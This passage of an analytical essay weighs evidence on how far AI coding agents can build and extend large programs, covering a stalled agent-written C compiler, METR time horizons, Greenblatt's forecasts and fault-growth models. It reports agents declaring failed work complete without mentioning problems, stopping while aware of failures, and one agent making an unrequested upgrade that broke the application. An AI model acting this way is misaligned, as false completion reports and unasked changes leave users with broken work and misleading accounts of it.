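Agents succeeded roughly three to five times as often on tasks where the program's behaviour was supposed to stay fixed. This fits the idea that extending a program is harder than reproducing one. But the comparison doesn't isolate that difference, because the speed and migration tasks start from a real codebase, while in most of the others the agent first has to write a large system. In the PHP interpreter task, the reference solution to the first request alone has about 37,000 lines.

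Much of the failure happens early, before the agent has much of its own work to break. In the first fifth of a series, Opus 5.5 still had a perfect record only 54.7% of the time, and by the last fifth this had fallen to 19.2%. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet run the later requests on correct code, so their results don't show how much of this decline comes from the agents' earlier mistakes and how much from harder requests.

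Only 12% of the failed requests ran to within five minutes of the time limit, so time wasn't the main obstacle. In 52% of the failures, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, the agent named something that was missing or failing but stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left.

Successful attempts differed from failed ones mainly in what the agents compared their work with. In one migration task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a component called Guice without being asked, and two web addresses stopped leading where they should. It didn't compare the result with the original application, and the fault remained. In another attempt at the same task, an agent made the same upgrade but checked the result against the original, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade.

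That remedy works for behaviour the program already had. For a new feature there is often no original to run, and the agent has to work out what users want. Cognition writes that, in its experience with Devin, models still struggle to infer users' intentions, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of a change. When it made its benchmark harder in October, with stricter grading and solutions that change 89% more lines, Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 47.5% to 26.3%. The benchmark changed in too many ways to tell which of these weaknesses lowered the scores most, but none of them would matter much to an agent that only has to match a finished program.

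## What the compiler's limit says about the growth of agent ability

Edwards saw Carlini's compiler as evidence of a practical limit on how much code the agents of the time could manage. But Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, listed the same compiler among his reasons to expect faster progress.

### Two readings of one stall

A pessimist could argue as follows:

1. The agents stopped making progress even though they had large test suites, a trusted compiler to compare with and a loop that never let them quit.
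2. They stopped because their changes kept breaking distant parts of the program.
3. To avoid this, an agent needs a working grasp of the whole program, which it can't build up if every session starts afresh.
4. Newer models will manage longer tasks without gaining that grasp.

If all four premises hold, agents will keep stalling on large programs. But the agents also failed to shrink the startup code, so breakage may not have been the main reason they stalled. Agents extended a different compiler, 105,000 lines long, without any record of how it was built, which counts against the third premise. The fourth premise is about how models change over time, so a single run with one model can't support it.

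An optimist could start from the history of the task:

1. Each Claude generation got further, from a compiler that barely worked to one that builds Linux.
2. Better models caused most of this improvement.
3. Opus 4.6 stopped at a harder version of the problems that stopped earlier models, not at a new kind of problem.
4. Models will keep improving.

Carlini may also have improved the tests and harness between attempts, which weakens the second premise. The third premise is the main point in dispute. Three generations also don't show how fast ability is growing. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. Compiling Linux takes more ability than passing the test suites, but nobody can say how much more.

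The stall alone is weak evidence for either side. Carlini's loop ran without end, so the agents were bound to stall at some point unless they finished the compiler, and in February 2026 both sides would have expected that. Suppose a stall was 95% likely if the pessimist is right and 80% likely if the optimist is. Someone who started at even odds should then give the pessimist only a 54% chance of being right. How the limit moves with newer models would be much stronger evidence.

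### What METR's time horizon measures

The usual measure of that movement is METR's time horizon. METR has skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the average time of the successful attempts. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model can work alone.

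METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. An agent also needs both of these to keep a growing program working.

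Growth has since sped up. In January 2026, the best model, Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. That month, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6, which wrote the compiler, had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

METR's next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks in November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. A 40-hour week would be at the top of Cotra's range.

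The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved nearly everything in the old set of tasks. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. The human times are also uncertain, since few people attempted the longest tasks and METR had to estimate some of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of 40 hours could be 17 or 92. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

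Ability can also grow unevenly even when time horizons double at a steady rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

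The compiler doesn't fit neatly on this scale. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system "where each fix reveals new problems" that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Carlini's project began as many small tasks and seems to have turned into a long one.

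### Why agents may improve faster on work they can check

In his April 2026 essay, Greenblatt argues that time horizons can grow faster than exponentially on some software tasks, provided the agent can check its work automatically and with little effort, and the task doesn't require ideas that nobody has published. The agent can then write a test suite, improve the program until it passes more tests, extend the suite and repeat. It will make bad decisions, but it can find most of them by running the tests and then try again.

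This method works under three conditions: a good enough test suite isn't too hard to write, running it takes few resources, and the agent can improve the program step by step once it sees what is wrong. Greenblatt expects it to work less well on software that depends on clever algorithms or on many processes running at once, because programmers can't easily build such software in small steps.

When a computer can easily grade a task, AI companies can train models on it, and the finished model can use the same kind of check while it works. Greenblatt thinks the second benefit matters a lot. He expects a large gap between tasks that agents can check themselves and tasks that only the trainers can check, and a smaller gap between the latter and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. BOBA-Bench belongs in the middle group because its tests are automatic but the agents can't see them, so its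 results are little evidence of how far agents can get when they can see the tests.

The claim of faster-than-exponential growth is based on error recovery. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake per 10 hours' worth of human work and finds and repairs 90% of these mistakes, so that one remains per 100 hours. If it repairs 95%, one remains per 200 hours, and if it repairs 97.5%, one remains per 400. The first doubling of the time between remaining mistakes requires the repair rate to rise by 5 percentage points, and the second requires only 2.5. An agent that repaired every mistake could work on a project of any length.

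But each doubling of the horizon also requires the agent to halve the share of mistakes it misses. If every halving takes the same amount of research, the horizon still grows only exponentially. It can grow faster only if the halvings get easier or agents stop missing any mistakes that matter. An agent will probably keep missing a regression that no test reveals, however long it works, so the argument depends heavily on the tests.

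### Greenblatt's own projects and his forecast

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects, which he doesn't identify, and he believes each would take 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, and a harness he had built kept the agents working. They completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful human work.

In one project, the agents came close to beating a large commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, their program looked likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its kind. The code was poor in both projects. The agents often chose the wrong thing to work on next and tended to treat the work as finished too early, so Greenblatt had to remind them of their goals and tell them to clean up. He also gave agents the hard AI research task of improving something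 experts had already optimised well. They achieved only the equivalent of a few days to a little over a week of expert work, mostly because they were bad at finding and choosing ideas.

From this and other evidence, Greenblatt estimated that on March 1 the 50% time horizon on easy-to-verify tasks was between a month and several years, if the agents could spend about as much as human workers would cost. He put this at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks and thought well over 100 times was plausible. He had earlier expected about four times. For the end of 2026, he forecast a horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%.

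Those two numbers can both be right if agents do very well on some projects and badly on others. Suppose agents can recover from any mistake in 60% of projects but get stuck within a day in the other 40%. Their 50% horizon would then be unlimited, and their 90% horizon would be less than a day. METR found a milder version of this with GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours for 50% reliability but only 70 minutes for 80%. Extending the same curve gives about 18 minutes for 90%.

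Agents could stall on this compiler and still complete most other projects of its size, so this one failure is compatible with Greenblatt's forecast. A single success wouldn't prove the forecast right either.

### How the forecast compares with the evidence

With a few weeks of 2026 left, nobody has published a direct measurement of the 50% horizon on easy-to-verify tasks, but METR's scale allows a rough estimate. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon on that scale is 40 hours and its horizon on easy-to-verify tasks is still 20 times as long, the second horizon is 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If it is 100 times as long, it is 4,000 hours, or two years. The forecast of "years" requires a multiple of at least 50, and "decades" would require about 1,000. METR changed its tasks in November, so the old multiple may no longer apply.

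Completed projects suggest a similar range. Agents essentially rebuilt gotree, which Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The port of Bun was probably much more work. If a programmer could translate and debug 100 lines an hour, Bun's 535,496 lines would take more than two and a half years. But Sumner supervised those agents closely, so the port doesn't show what they could have done alone.

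Greenblatt's forecast assumes a budget close to the cost of human work. In SWE-Marathon, no agent solved 30% of the 40-to-400-hour tasks, but an average attempt cost far less than weeks of an expert's time. This result is therefore weaker evidence against the forecast than it would be if the agents had spent close to the human cost.

A 50% horizon of several months seems well supported, and a year or two is plausible, but nothing published supports a horizon of decades. The 90% forecast of hours or days looks better supported. Even in MirrorCode, where agents could check nearly everything, the best model at launch fully solved only 56% of the programs, and some of those were small.

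### Work that a crowd of newcomers could do

One reply to Greenblatt's essay questions whether these tasks are really long. It proposes measuring a project's real horizon by supposing that an unlimited supply of people work on it, each for a limited time before leaving. The horizon is the shortest time per person that would still let them finish the project.

For rebuilding an existing program, that time could be short. A newcomer can pick one failing test, run the original to see the correct behavior, write the missing piece and rerun the tests to check that nothing else broke. According to the reply, a person with a few days could reliably make progress this way, so a project that would take one person a year might have a horizon of only a few days or a week. The crowd would make a huge number of mistakes in behavior the tests didn't cover, and its code would be hard to maintain. AI rebuilds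 fail in roughly this way, according to the reply.

If this is right, success on huge checkable projects depends a lot on how easily people can divide them, and it shouldn't carry over to projects that people can't divide. Greenblatt accepted that the horizon might be a few days on this measure, but answered that a short horizon would then matter more, because an agent that can match a crowd of people who each stay for a week could speed up AI research a lot. An ordinary one-week horizon would matter less, in his view. He added that agents are already very good at picking up a complicated project from written notes, so they may suit this way of working better than people do.

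Carlini's project resembles such a crowd, with its nearly 2,000 separate sessions. When the agents all got stuck on the same Linux failure, Carlini got them making progress again by dividing the work into smaller pieces, without changing the model.

The problems left at the end also fit this explanation. A newcomer could write an assembler from a processor's manual and compare its output with GCC's, and Claude apparently finished one soon after Carlini's post. But the waste in the oversized startup code was probably spread over thousands of instructions, so no single failing test pointed to a faulty line, and a newcomer would have had no small piece to start with.

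Regehr's repairs support the same conclusion. He reduced each fault to a program of a few lines, and a model given none of the project's history then fixed it. Some work therefore seemed beyond the agents' ability only because nobody had yet divided it into smaller pieces. It seems quite likely that progress stalled when the work became hard to divide, though Carlini's account is too brief to confirm this. If so, better tools for isolating faults might have extended what the agents could do as much as a better model would.

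### Small gains near the threshold

Belady and Lehman's model of repairs that add faults explains why a slightly more reliable agent might be able to extend a project much further. In this model, the largest program a team can maintain is proportional to 1 − *r*, where *r* is the average number of faults added per fix. If an agent improves from *r* = 0.95 to 0.90, this size doubles on the same budget, while an improvement from 0.50 to 0.45 would raise it by only 10%. Two agents with similar scores on short tasks could therefore maintain programs of very different sizes if *r* is close to 1 for both.

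But *r* may rise as a program grows and its parts become more entangled. Suppose an agent has an *r* of 0.5 at 10,000 lines, and *r* rises by 0.1 with each doubling in size. Then *r* reaches 1 after five doublings, at 320,000 lines, and the agent stalls. A better agent that starts at 0.4, with *r* rising at the same rate, stalls one doubling later, at 640,000 lines.

| How *r* changes with each doubling in size | Limit if *r* starts at 0.5 | Limit if *r* starts at 0.4 |
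| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises by 0.1 | 320,000 lines | 640,000 lines |
| Rises by 0.05 | About 10 million lines | About 41 million lines |
| Levels off below 1 | None from *r* alone | None from *r* alone |

The bottom row corresponds to Greenblatt's agent that can recover from its mistakes indefinitely, although its budget would still limit the program's size. In the top row, the curve keeps rising, as the optimist expects, but a limit keeps returning, as the pessimist expects.

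No experiment has measured *r* for the same agent at several program sizes, so nobody knows which row is closest to reality. The slight rise in BOBA-Bench's failure rate over twenty requests doesn't show which one is, because that rate counts failed requests instead of faults per repair. The port of Bun shows only that *r* can stay below 1 in a very large program under unusually good conditions.

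### The pace of progress at Anthropic

How soon a better model arrives also matters. In the summer and autumn of 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

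The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

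Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, shortened its forecasts a lot in response to the report. In August, its most bullish member gave a 50% chance that before 2029, companies would choose automated AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect this to happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

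A faster pace shortens the wait for a model that can get the compiler past the stall. If that model would have taken a year at the old pace, it would take six months at twice the pace. The faster pace helps only if the benchmarks in the index measure what the agents lacked. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. That improvement should help with the compiler's failing tests, but it is weaker evidence that the model would design the code well enough to keep extending it.

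### The case for slower progress

Critics of the fast forecasts mostly accept the gains on checkable tasks but doubt that they carry over to other work. Epoch AI analyzed several measures and found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have concentrated their training. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

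Results from ordinary work are also discouraging. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. But he compares real work with extrapolated horizons, not with METR's own measurements, and the internal work includes research that is hard to check. Greenblatt's argument would lead us to expect a large gap.

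Others expect the growth itself to slow. *METR Time Horizons* noted early in 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. The doubling time reported in November still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hasn't appeared yet. But METR's mixed set of tasks also shows no clear sign of the faster-than-exponential growth that Greenblatt sees on easy-to-verify tasks.

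The researcher Ege Erdil argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025 that an intelligence explosion is a long way off, because full automation would need much more computing power and changes across the whole economy. This argument covers far more than software, so Erdil could be right even if agents finish a C compiler next month.

The two camps disagree mainly about what the compiler shows about other large programs. A compiler is among the easiest large programs to check because it has a written standard and a reference program to compare against. If agents still can't finish one, Greenblatt's argument is much weaker. Finishing one wouldn't refute the slower forecasts, though, because most large programs have neither a standard nor a reference program.

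### What a rerun should show

No forecaster appears to have published a prediction for a rerun of the compiler task, but the arguments imply different results. The most useful rerun would give a newer model the code as it stood when Opus 4.6 stalled, with the same tests, harness and budget. A second group of agents, still running Opus 4.6, would get random test programs and a tool that shrinks each failing program to a few lines.

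| | Agents lack a grasp of large systems | The stall is a point on a rising curve | The work no longer came apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newer model, old tools | Repairs isolated faults, then stalls at about the same size | Gets much further and fits the startup code into 32 KB | Gets somewhat further, then stalls on faults it can't isolate |
| Opus 4.6, better tools | Gains little | Gains little | Gets clearly further |
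| Faults added per fix | Climbs back towards 1 soon | Stays low until the program is much larger | Stays low only where agents can isolate failures |

Greenblatt would presumably expect the newer model to do better, but to need a few reminders and leave some ugly code. The reply about newcomers suggests that better tools would matter as much. If more than one explanation is right, a newer model with better tools should do best.

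Anthropic has published later versions of the compiler, so the researchers would have to stop the agents from looking them up. A newer model may even have been trained on them. Asking for a feature that the public versions lack, such as support for another processor, would reduce this problem.

They should also let the newer model continue until it stalls again or finishes. If it merely gets past the old limit, the pessimist can reply that there is another limit a little further on, as in the top row of the table of limits. The size at which it next stalls would show how far one generation of progress had moved the limit. Repeating the run a few times, at roughly $20,000 each on a budget like Carlini's, would show how much of that movement was luck.
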